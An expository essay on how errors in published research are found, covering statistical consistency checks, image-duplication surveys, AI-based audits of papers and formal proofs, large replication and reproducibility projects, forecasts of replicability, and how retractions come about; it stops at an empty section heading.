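The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) needs even less information. If people answer a question with whole numbers, their total must also be a whole number, so only certain means are possible. Suppose that 23 people rate something from 1 to 7 and an article reports a mean of 3.45. The total would have to be 23 × 3.45 = 79.35. The nearest possible totals, 79 and 80, give means of 3.43 and 3.48, so either the reported mean or the number of people is wrong.

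The test loses power as samples grow. With 23 people, only 23 of every 100 two-decimal means are possible, so a mean with random final digits would fail 77% of the time. With 80 people it would fail only 20% of the time, and with 100 or more, every two-decimal mean is possible.

Brown and Heathers (2017), in *The GRIM Test*, looked at 260 psychology articles and could apply the test to 71. Thirty-six of these reported at least one impossible mean, and 16 reported several. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received them for nine. All nine contained at least one genuine reporting error, and three needed extensive corrections. Other impossible means had mostly mundane causes, such as a participant skipping a question. It would be unsafe to assume that the errors in the 12 articles whose data were not shared were equally innocent.

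### Duplicated images

Much of the evidence in laboratory biology is photographic. For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Bik, Casadevall and Fang looked for papers that presented the same image as the result of different experiments. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, examined the figures in 20,621 papers from 40 journals by eye, and a case counted only if both of her co-authors agreed.

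Researchers found problematic images in 782 papers, or 3.8% of those they checked. About 30% of these cases were simple duplications, such as the same photograph appearing twice under different labels. These could easily be filing mistakes. In another 45%, someone had shifted, rotated or flipped the image, and in the remaining 25% someone had altered it, for example by copying one part of a picture onto another. The researchers judged that at least half of the cases suggested deliberate manipulation. Rates ranged from 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which had screened images before publication since 2002, to over 12% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. Journals attract different authors, so screening may not explain the whole gap.

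In *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication* (2018), Bik, Fang and colleagues examined 960 papers in *Molecular and Cellular Biology* and found duplicated images in 59. After inquiries, the journal judged the problem serious enough to retract five of these papers, about one in twelve. It corrected 41 and took no action on the other 13.

### Implausible trial data

John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, looks for signs of fabrication or error in the table that describes patients at the start of a trial. If researchers assign patients at random, the groups should differ in age, weight and other characteristics by about as much as chance predicts. Invented data may make the groups too similar, and failed randomisation can make them too different. For each trial, Carlisle combined these comparisons into a single p-value. In honest, well-run trials, these values should spread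 evenly between 0 and 1, so 10% should fall below 0.05 or above 0.95.

Carlisle applied this method to 5,087 trials from eight journals in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling in 5087 randomised, controlled trials in anaesthetic and general medical journals* (2017). Among trials that journals had not retracted, 15.2% fell near one end or the other, about 5 percentage points more than expected. Among the 72 retracted trials, 43% did.

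The excess has causes other than fraud, as the paper's title indicates, so it does not measure how common fraud is. The method assumes that a trial's baseline measurements are independent, but some are correlated, such as height and weight. Authors also often label a standard error as a standard deviation, which makes ordinary data look very strange. When the *New England Journal of Medicine* looked into the most suspicious of its trials, most had innocent explanations of this sort. One exception was PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, in which some participants had not been individually randomised. The journal retracted the report and published a new analysis with more cautious conclusions.

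Carlisle later screened trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*, a journal he helps to edit, and reported the results in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021). He judged that 14% of 526 trials contained false data and that 8% were "zombies", his term for the most badly compromised trials. He found false data in 44% of trials when he had a spreadsheet of individual patients, but in only 2% when he had just the manuscript. Part of this gap arose because he at first requested spreadsheets mainly from authors he already suspected. But some signs of fabrication, such as blocks of identical values copied from one patient to another, are visible only in the spreadsheet, which reviewers seldom see.

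### Language models as auditors

Each of these detectors looks for one kind of trace, but a language model, an AI system trained to predict text, can check a whole paper for many kinds of mistake at once. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to audit 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at ICLR, NeurIPS or the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). One copy of the model searched each paper for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. A second copy rechecked each flag, discarded those it classified as false alarms and marked any that might change a result or seriously mislead a reader. The researchers told both copies to ignore matters of opinion, such as novelty and experimental design.

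The system flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of papers. Most of these mistakes were minor, such as 500 optimisation steps in one paper's text but 1,000 in a table. The system marked a potentially substantive mistake in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers. Some of these were clearly serious. In a 2020 ICLR paper on optimal control, the authors divided one probability distribution by another where the ratio does not exist, which invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

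Bianchi and colleagues drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag. They divided the papers among themselves, checked all 316 flags, and confirmed 263 (83%). They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes to be substantive. The system had marked 76 as substantive, 62 of which were among those 86. The false alarms often came from the software that converted each PDF to text. In one case, it dropped a square root sign, and the model then reported a correct formula as wrong. Another false alarm concerned a symbol that the authors had defined clearly but used in an unusual way.

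This is a better check than most AI audits have had, but the checkers had built the tool and could see its reasoning when they judged each flag. The sample came only from papers the tool had rated as seriously flawed, so its accuracy may differ on the rest.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the system found 60% of them. If the 83% and 60% figures held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60, or about 6.5, objective mistakes. This estimate is rough because the 60% comes from planted mistakes.

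Flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices do not fully account for the rise, because flags also increased when Bianchi and colleagues gave the system only the first ten pages. Authors may have become more careless, or their papers may contain more mathematics and tables per page, which creates more opportunities for error.

### Searching for counterexamples

A single counterexample can refute a mathematical claim. MathArena, a project that tests language models on mathematics, used this fact to audit papers on arXiv, a preprint server that does not peer-review papers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted each paper's main theorems and searched for explicit counterexamples, which the project then verified and sorted by severity. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, summarises the results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026).

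| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the meaning is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The later rate for major errors reflects only two papers with such errors. If the rate had stayed at 6%, about eight would have been expected, and the chance of finding two or fewer would have been only about 1%. The rate therefore probably did fall, but the size of the fall is very uncertain because the sample is small. The true later rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%.

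Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Colleagues had told him they now do this, and more than a quarter of arXiv papers from those two months acknowledged some use of AI. He also suggests that more of the recent work is partly AI-generated, and that models may be worse at spotting errors in AI-written arguments.

If the first explanation is right, the papers have improved, but probably by less than the figures suggest, because authors who use a similar model remove the errors this audit can find and leave the others. If the second is right, errors may be as common as before and the audit has become worse at finding them, which would be a case of correlated errors between author and checker. Mathematicians could help separate the two explanations by closely reading a sample of the recent papers in which the model found nothing.

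A search for counterexamples also misses any true theorem with a faulty proof. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, gives an example from his own work. He used ChatGPT to check a paper he had published in 2023, and its output identified a mistake in the proof of one theorem but still treated the theorem as true. His co-author had pointed out the same mistake months earlier. Castillo-Ramirez writes that mathematicians often know of errors like this without anyone correcting the paper.

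He had checked a few dozen published papers in this way. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. The sample is small, and he does not know what the AI missed. But he makes a good practical point that a reader can often confirm a specific counterexample in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

### Google DeepMind's translations into Lean

Google DeepMind has attempted something closer to certifying every proof. In early December 2026 it released a collection of mathematics and computer science papers that AI, mostly Google's own Gemini 4, had rewritten in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) reports an outside count of 27,939 papers on 5 December. The collection's 42 repositories span dates from before 1500 to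 2026, but Noles notes in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* that 19 are still empty and that 94% of the papers date from 2020 or later.

When the model could not prove a claim, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and had Lean check the counterexample. According to Noles, 1,109 papers, or 4.0%, have a section headed "Refuted Key Results". The share was 2.1% in mathematics and 5.9% in computer science.

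Some of these flagged errors are easy to fix. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) describes a paper on Bayesian learning whose authors had assumed a certain loss reaches its minimum. The model gave a counterexample, a curve that falls towards zero forever without reaching it, then added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems.

Others look more damaging. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, a brief by miho on the Czech site Root.cz, describes a 2025 article in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* that claims certain averages approach one. The model constructed a case in which their real part stays at one half. It offered a repair for this claim but not for several other problems in the article. A paper from the 2026 computer science conference ICALP adds a rule to a proof system to make it more powerful. The model disputed three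 of the paper's claims on the grounds that the new rule already follows from the old ones.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,109 papers contain a real error. Lean guarantees that a counterexample refutes the statement written in Lean, but the AI may have mistranslated the paper. It may have overlooked a condition stated elsewhere or worked from an early draft. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that people still need to verify that each Lean version matches its paper. 新智元 reports that, according to the project's records, AI agents had reviewed the entries and nobody had contacted the papers' authors.

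The other 96% are not certified either. A mistranslated statement may be easier to prove than the original, and even when the translation is faithful, the new proof may avoid a mistake in the published one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) stress in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI can change the meaning of a text until Lean accepts it, so acceptance does not show that the original argument was right. Some of the proofs also assume established results because nobody has formalised them yet. Radar Digital notes that the project records these assumptions so that others can audit them.

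### From flags to error rates

These audits give very different rates, mainly because they look for different things.

| Audit | Looked for | Papers checked | Flagged | Serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuijten and colleagues | Inconsistent p-values | 16,695 | 50% | 13% had one that changed significance |
| Brown and Heathers | Impossible means | 71 | 51% | 3 of the 9 with data needed extensive corrections |
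| Bik and colleagues | Duplicated images | 20,621 | 3.8% | At least half of these looked deliberate |
| Carlisle (2017) | Implausible baseline tables | 5,015 unretracted | 15.2%, with 10% expected | Unknown |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Objective mistakes | 2,500 | 99% | About 27% flagged as potentially substantive |
| MathArena, earlier papers | Counterexamples | 656 | 64% | 6% |
| Google DeepMind | Claims refuted in Lean | 27,939 | 4.0% | Unknown |

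None of these audits measures how often published papers are wrong. A fully invented dataset that is analysed correctly will pass both statcheck and GRIM. A false positive that arose by chance can pass every test in the table, because its numbers are consistent, its images are genuine and its mathematics is correct. The rates also can't simply be added up, because they come from different fields and the same paper may fail several tests.

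False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose that 2% of papers have a false central claim, and that a detector finds 60% of these but also wrongly flags 3% of sound papers. It will flag 4.1% of all papers, and about seven in ten of those flags will be wrong. If instead 6% of papers have a false central claim, and the detector still finds 60% of them but wrongly flags only 0.4% of sound papers, it will flag 4.0% of all papers, and about nine in ten flags will be right. An audit that reports 4% could therefore describe either literature, and people would need to check a random sample of its flags to tell which.

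False flags become a bigger problem when a detector checks many results in each paper. The articles in the statcheck audit had about 15 readable p-values each. If the program wrongly flagged 1% of correct p-values, independently, 14% of articles with no errors would get at least one flag. If it wrongly flagged 4%, the share would rise to 46%. In a later validation study, Nuijten and colleagues put the program's specificity between 96% and 100%, depending on its settings and on what counts as an error. The finding that half of articles have an inconsistency is therefore less certain than it looks. The 13% figure is more reliable, since the hand-checked articles gave a similar result.

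Even a perfect audit of published papers would not show how well peer review works, because it leaves out the papers that reviewers rejected. Suppose two journals each receive 1,000 submissions, and about 5% of the papers each one publishes are flawed. The first received 50 flawed papers and accepted 35, along with 665 of the 950 sound ones. Its reviewers accepted 70% of both groups, so they were no more likely to reject a flawed paper than a sound one. The second received 200 flawed papers and accepted only 29, along with 560 of the 800 sound ones. Its reviewers rejected 86% of the flawed papers, yet an auditor would find about the same share of flawed papers in both journals. Telling the two apart requires auditing the submissions as well, as Carlisle did at *Anaesthesia*, but journals rarely let outsiders see the papers they reject.

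## Replication projects

Audits of published papers can miss false positives that arose by chance, so researchers have to test the claims on new data. Large teams have done this for hundreds of published findings, mostly in psychology and the social sciences, and roughly half have replicated.

### How significant results come to be false

The share of significant results that are false can be far higher than 5%, even though only about one in twenty tests of a non-existent effect gives a significant result. The share also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true and on the studies' statistical power, which is the probability of a significant result when the effect is real.

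Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked through the arithmetic. Let *h* be the prior probability that a tested hypothesis is true, *w* the power and α the significance threshold. True positives then make up a fraction *hw* of all tests, and false positives a fraction (1 − *h*)α. The share of significant findings that are true is

*hw* / [*hw* + (1 − *h*)α]

If researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 50% power and a 5% significance threshold, they can expect to detect 50 real effects and get 45 false positives from the 900 false hypotheses, so 53% of their significant findings are true. With 20% power, they would detect 20 real effects and still get 45 false positives, and the share would fall to 31%. A significant result is therefore less likely to be true when power is low. *The N-Pact Factor* calls it a common misconception among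 researchers that power stops mattering once a result is significant.

The example so far assumes that researchers behave perfectly. In practice, they can choose which patients to exclude, which subgroups to examine and which outcome to emphasise, and they may settle on whatever gives a significant result. Ioannidis uses *u* for the share of otherwise non-significant analyses that researchers report as significant. If *u* is 10%, the team with 50% power gains 5 more true findings and about 86 more false ones, so only 30% of its significant findings are true.

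Selective publication has a similar effect. Suppose five teams test each of the 1,000 hypotheses, again with 50% power, and journals publish only significant results. At least one team will get a significant result for 97 of the 100 true hypotheses, but also for 204 of the 900 false ones. So about a third of the hypotheses with published support are true. If all five teams published, readers could see that most tests of a typical false hypothesis had not produced a significant result.

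The published record looks selected for significant results. The SCORE team extracted every claim from 200 papers in the social and behavioural sciences and estimated that 89.6% were statistically significant. Even if every hypothesis researchers tested were true, the share of significant results could not exceed the average power of the tests. So unless researchers tested almost only true hypotheses, with about 90% power, many null results were never published.

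Whether most published findings are false depends on inputs that nobody has measured well. Ioannidis's estimates of the chance that a finding is true range from about 85%, for a large, well-run randomised trial of a treatment with an even chance of working, to far below 1%, for searches through thousands of genes. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect but thought the proof partly circular. They argued that Ioannidis's model weakens the evidence from any study so much that no study can strongly support a hypothesis. Ioannidis answered that even without bias, most findings from research other than large or randomised studies would probably be false. The model also treats each hypothesis as simply true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous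 universe?* examines the more realistic case in which effects can be of any size.

The same arithmetic shows why replication is useful. If other researchers repeat the 95 significant studies from the first example with 90% power, 45 of the 50 true findings and about 2 of the 45 false ones will be significant again. Of the findings that are significant both times, 95% are true. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) made this point in a paper subtitled *But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*.

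### SCORE's replications

SCORE's replication study is the broadest so far. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, began with a random sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Teams started work on 198 papers and completed 164, from 54 journals. The final set is not a random sample, because the coordinators had to find researchers with the right skills and resources for each study, and expensive studies were more likely to drop out. Nobody knows whether the missing studies would have replicated more or less often than the completed ones.

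Each team tried to get the original materials and wrote a detailed plan. Independent reviewers assessed the plan, as did at least one of the original authors if any agreed to. The team then preregistered the plan, meaning they filed it publicly before doing the research. Some teams recruited new participants, while others tested the claim in existing data that the original authors had not used. Among the papers whose effects could be put on a common scale, the median sample was 545 in the replications and 206 in the originals. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported.

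Of the 274 claims tested, 151 (55.1%) replicated, meaning the new result was significant and showed the same pattern. Some papers contributed several claims. When Tyner and colleagues gave each paper equal weight, the rate was 49.3% (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). Rates by discipline ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but only 13 education papers were tested, and the differences between disciplines were no larger than chance could produce.

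Effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 means one variable accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, while 0.10 means about 1%. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project tested only positive results. A small study of a modest effect usually reaches significance only when chance exaggerates the effect, so the effects reported as significant are too large on average.

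The replication rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The criterion with the highest pass rate was whether the original and new data, when pooled, gave a significant result. This is generous because the original data were already significant, possibly because of selective publication. The criterion with the lowest pass rate was whether the original estimate fell inside the replication's confidence interval. This is harsh on large replications, whose intervals are narrow, and it also fails replications that find a stronger effect than the original. It is useful to readers who need to know the size of an effect, but the significance criterion is enough for those who only want to know whether there is one.

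### Earlier projects in other fields

The earlier projects chose their studies in different ways. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 18 experiments from two leading economics journals. Many of the same researchers then repeated 21 experiments for *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* (2018). The 2016 and 2018 projects covered nearly every eligible experiment in their journals, but only experiments of a kind that is fairly cheap to repeat were eligible.

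Errington, Mathur and colleagues planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but completed only 50 experiments from 23 (*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, 2021). The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative instead sampled ordinary work. It chose three common laboratory methods: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity and a maze used to study anxiety in rodents. It planned to repeat each experiment in three laboratories (Amaral, Neves and colleagues, *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative*, 2019).

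| Project | What the researchers repeated | Criterion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 100 studies from three journals | Significant in the same direction | 36% |
| Economics (2016) | 18 laboratory experiments from two journals | Significant in the same direction | 61% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 social science experiments | Significant in the same direction | 62% |
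| Cancer biology (2021) | 50 experiments from 23 papers | Met most of five criteria (positive results only) | 40% |
| Brazilian biomedicine (2025) | Experiments using three common methods | Several criteria, applied separately | 15% to 45% |
| SCORE (2026) | 164 papers from 54 journals | Significant with the same pattern | 49% |

The psychology project's result is often reported as 39%, the share of replications that the replicating teams judged successful. Its replications had an average power of 92% to detect the original effects. The *Nature* and *Science* project used samples about five times as large as the originals so that it could detect effects half the reported size. This may be one reason for its higher success rate.

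These figures are not a sound basis for ranking fields. The economics project had 11 successes in 18 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 83%, and the interval for the *Nature* and *Science* project is nearly as wide. Economics had the lowest rate of any discipline in SCORE. The laboratory results in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* look worse than most of the social science results, but they range from 15% to 45% depending on the criterion.

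Effects shrank more consistently. They averaged about half the original size in the psychology project and in the *Nature* and *Science* project, and about two thirds in the economics project. In cancer biology, the median effect was 85% smaller than the original. Readers who take published effect sizes at face value will therefore usually expect too large an effect, even from findings that replicate.

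### What a failed replication means

A replication can fail even though the original claim is true, because of chance, changed conditions or a poor copy of the study. Tyner and colleagues accept all three possibilities and warn against treating a single failure as a refutation.

The projects relied mainly on high power to guard against chance, but they calculated it for the effect sizes in the original papers. If the true effect is half the reported size, a replication with 99.6% power to detect the reported effect has only about 64% power to detect the real one. If the true effect is 40% of the reported size, which is close to the fall in SCORE's medians, power drops to about 45%.

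SCORE's results could come from a literature in which nearly every effect was real but much smaller than reported, or from one in which half the effects did not exist and the rest were reported accurately. The truth is probably a mixture. In either case the original papers misled their readers, about the size of effects in the first and about their existence in the second.

This also affects how much a reader should learn from one failed replication. If a finding has a 53% chance of being true, as in the first example, a failed replication with 64% power lowers that chance to about 30%. A failed replication with 99% power to detect the true effect lowers it to about 1%. A successful replication with 64% power raises the chance from 53% to 97%, provided the replicators did not select their results. A success is therefore often more informative than a failure, unless the replication is large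 enough to detect a small effect.

Changed conditions are harder to rule out. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, or switch to the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which of Obama's characteristics mattered to the original claim, and the original paper may not specify them.

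SCORE's own results show some sign of real differences between original studies and replications. In 9.7% of the papers, weighted by claim, the replication produced a significant result with the opposite pattern. If none of the effects existed, chance would produce such a result only about 2.5% of the time. Some of these effects may reverse in other settings, but errors or confounding in either study could also be responsible.

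Changed conditions have not held up well as a general explanation for failed replications. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 psychology findings with about 15,000 participants in 36 countries and territories. About half replicated, and the results varied more with the effect being studied than with the sample or setting. If hidden differences between populations explained most failures, an effect that failed in one place should often have succeeded in another. However, the project could not test changes over time because all the laboratories worked in the same period.

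In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole and colleagues (2020) directly tested the objection that replications fail because they are poor copies of the original studies. They took ten replications from the 2015 psychology project whose designs had worried the original authors, revised the designs, put them through peer review, and ran both the old and new versions in several laboratories. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised designs and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Expert review of the designs therefore made almost no difference. Ten studies can't settle the question for every field, but these were the replications in which poor design seemed most likely to be the problem.

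Missing details about methods may be a bigger problem in laboratory biology, where small differences in technique can matter a lot. The cancer biology team could not write a full protocol for any of its 193 planned experiments without asking the original authors for more information. If a replication fails because of a missing detail, the original claim may still be true. But readers could not have repeated the experiment from the original paper either, so the paper supported its claim less than it seemed to.

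A successful replication can also mislead. Tyner and colleagues point out that two studies can share a confounding factor or a faulty measure and so repeat the same mistake. This is a particular risk when both rely on observational data. For example, repeated surveys will find that children with more books at home read better, whether or not the books are the cause. Replicators used existing data for 66 of SCORE's 164 papers, and 51% of these replicated, compared with 48% of the papers for which teams collected new data. Neither figure measures how often the original researchers interpreted their results correctly.

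### Repeating and varying the original analysis

If the original data are available, checking the analysis is much cheaper than running a new study, and a paper should pass that check easily.

In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers for SCORE. They reproduced 53.6% of the papers precisely, or 73.5% when they also counted approximate matches, with numbers within 15% of the originals and p-values within 0.05.

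The failures do not all reflect errors by the original authors. According to the Center for Open Science, when the authors had shared both data and code, 77% of papers were precisely reproducible and 91% at least approximately so. When the analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, the figures were 11% and 38%. Rebuilding a dataset from a short description involves many guesses, which the analysts could easily get wrong. The 9% of papers that failed even with shared data and code are more worrying, since the analysts had much less to guess.

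Missing materials are often the larger obstacle. Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018), in *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, requested the data and code behind 204 computational papers in *Science*. All were published after the journal introduced a rule in 2011 requiring authors to share such materials on request. They obtained materials for 44% of the papers and could reproduce the findings of 26%.

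Stricter journal rules seem to improve reproducibility. Saunders notes in *Half the Building Is Still Standing* that in SCORE, 70.5% of papers from journals with policies on sharing or checking were precisely reproducible, against 40.7% of the others. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) examined 110 papers from 2022 and 2023 and found that 85% of claims were reproducible. All the papers came from journals that require authors to share data and code, and most of these journals also employ an editor to check the materials. The papers were not a random sample, and the researchers call their result a possible upper bound.

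Reproducing an analysis does not show that it was a sensible one. To test robustness, SCORE gave the data from each of 100 studies to at least five analysts, who worked independently and chose their own methods. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports how their results compared with the originals:

- 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size, within 0.05 standard deviations, and 57% came within a range four times as wide.
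- 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% supported the opposite conclusion.

The percentages are shares of reanalyses, not of papers, so they don't show how often all the analysts of a study agreed. Still, a single published analysis can leave a good deal of uncertainty unreported. If one reasonable analyst in four would have reached a different conclusion, an author who tried several analyses could often have found one that gave the preferred answer.

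Brodeur and colleagues found direct signs of this kind of selection. In the published papers, an unusually large number of test statistics fell just above the threshold for significance, but the reanalyses showed no such excess. Overall, 72% of the significant estimates remained significant in the same direction, but only 45% did when the reanalysts changed how the outcome was measured. Teams with more coding experience found the results less robust, which suggests that less experienced teams missed some problems.

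### Predicting which findings will replicate

Readers would need fewer replications if experts could tell which findings would fail to replicate. Two SCORE teams collected forecasts for 3,000 papers. One ran prediction markets, in which participants traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, so the price served as a probability. The other had small groups discuss each claim before giving their estimates. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, checked the forecasts against 37 replications. The markets were right 73% of the time and the groups 68%.

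That is clearly better than guessing, which would be right about half the time, but it leaves roughly three forecasts in ten wrong. Forecasters also tend to be too optimistic. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) asked researchers about 28 classic findings on social behaviour and decision-making. The markets predicted that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. Markets overestimated the rate by a similar 14 percentage points in the pooled data from four earlier projects, which Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) had analysed in *Predicting replicability*.

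Some of the information forecasters use is not very specialised. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, people without a doctorate in psychology correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when the researchers told them how strong the original evidence was. So implausible claims and weak evidence are warning signs that readers can often recognise. Peer reviewers presumably could as well, but journals rarely ask them how likely a result is to replicate.

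SCORE originally aimed to automate such forecasts, but its first attempts failed. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, tested three systems and found that none could tell replicable claims from the rest. The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in three rounds, scoring entries by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

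No team beat 0.25 in the first round. The teams then received that round's outcomes to learn from, and in the second round every team's best model beat 0.25. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. In the third round, only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. That round used 41 claims about health behaviour, whereas the earlier claims had come from SCORE, so the models may have learned patterns that do not carry over well to other kinds of study.

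Even so, the third-round models separated strong claims from weak ones to some degree. Of the fifth of claims they scored highest, 61% replicated, compared with 29% of the fifth they scored lowest. The models aren't accurate enough to replace replication, since a policymaker who relied on the top-rated claims would be wrong about four times in ten. Their forecasts could help funders decide which findings to test first, especially if funders also considered how much depends on each finding.

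### How often anyone replicates a study

Outside these projects, researchers rarely publish replications. *Replications in Psychology Research* (Makel, Plucker and Hegarty, 2012) searched articles published since 1900 in 100 leading psychology journals and estimated that about 1% were replications. *Facts Are More Important Than Novelty* (Makel and Plucker, 2014) found that 0.13% of articles in leading education journals were replications. *Replication studies in economics* (Mueller-Langer and colleagues, 2019) reported a rate of about 0.1% in leading economics journals between 1974 and 2014.

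These figures probably understate how much checking goes on. The searches depended on authors describing their work as a replication, and researchers often repeat a result privately before building on it. Important findings also attract more attention. But other researchers don't learn about private failures, and published replications are not always independent. In both psychology and education, replications were less likely to succeed when none of their authors had worked on the original study.

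Replication therefore catches few errors in practice, however good it is as a test. If replication would expose 95% of the false positives tested, but researchers replicate only 1% of findings, chosen at random, they will expose fewer than 1% of the false positives in the literature. They would do better if they could identify doubtful findings in advance. But even if every replication targeted a false positive, most false positives would go undetected if they far outnumbered replications.

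One replication is not always enough either. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of 600 reported associations between gene variants and common diseases. Researchers had studied only 166 of them three or more times, and just six of those replicated consistently.

Replications are rare mostly for practical reasons. A replication can cost as much as the original study, and it usually does less for a researcher's career. The New York Times (2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated a published AI study and could not match its results, but a journal rejected her paper for lack of novelty. In archaeology, nearly 50 years passed before an independent team re-examined the age of Monte Verde, a site in Chile that had become important evidence for early settlement of the Americas. The new team dated the site to between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago instead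 of about 14,500. The original researchers dispute the new dates.

AI agents may make it cheaper to rerun an analysis, but someone still has to pay for new participants, animals or laboratory work. The US National Institutes of Health plans to fund replications of key ideas and to start a journal for the results. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of its institutes, told the newspaper that such schemes need expensive, long-term commitments from the government. He also doubted that more places to publish replications would be enough to make universities value them in hiring and promotion.

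## Retraction and correction records

An audit or a failed replication changes the public record only if a journal publishes a notice. Databases now list tens of thousands of retractions, which show how often and how quickly journals act. These records are much less useful for estimating how many papers are wrong, because most errors never lead to a notice.

### How a retraction comes about

The process usually starts with a complaint from the authors, a reader, or one of the volunteers, often called sleuths, who look for suspect papers and discuss them on PubPeer, a website for comments on published work. The editor or the publisher's integrity staff then ask the authors for an explanation, and often ask their university to investigate. If the university refuses to investigate or has not finished, COPE's criteria, as Science Editor lists them, allow the editor to publish an expression of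 concern in the meantime.

The process can begin quickly. The *BMJ* published a trial of a stem-cell treatment on 29 October 2025 and attached an expression of concern two weeks later. According to BMJ Group's *The BMJ retracts stem cell trial*, critics had noticed that the trial included patients outside its age limits and reported inconsistent participant numbers. The publisher's staff investigated, and the journal retracted the trial.

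Authors rarely initiate retractions, at least in medicine. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, examined 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found that journals had initiated 85% of the retractions and authors 9%. Authors had a larger role in an older survey of all fields. Grieneisen and Zhang (2012), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature*, found that 56% of the 3,510 notices identifying who had called for the retraction listed at least some of the authors. That share may include authors who agreed to a retraction after an editor confronted them. Only 10% of the notices mentioned an investigation by the authors' institution, but 38% of those for alleged misconduct did.

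Everyone with the power to act on a flawed paper has something to lose by doing so. Authors risk their jobs and future grants. Universities investigate their own staff, and funders can penalise the university as well as the researcher. A publisher that retracts a paper admits that its review failed and may face legal trouble from the authors. Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, argue that delay is risky too, since a publisher could be liable if patients are harmed after it has been warned about a paper. Critics who report problems have little to gain, and some have received legal threats.

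### How often journals retract papers

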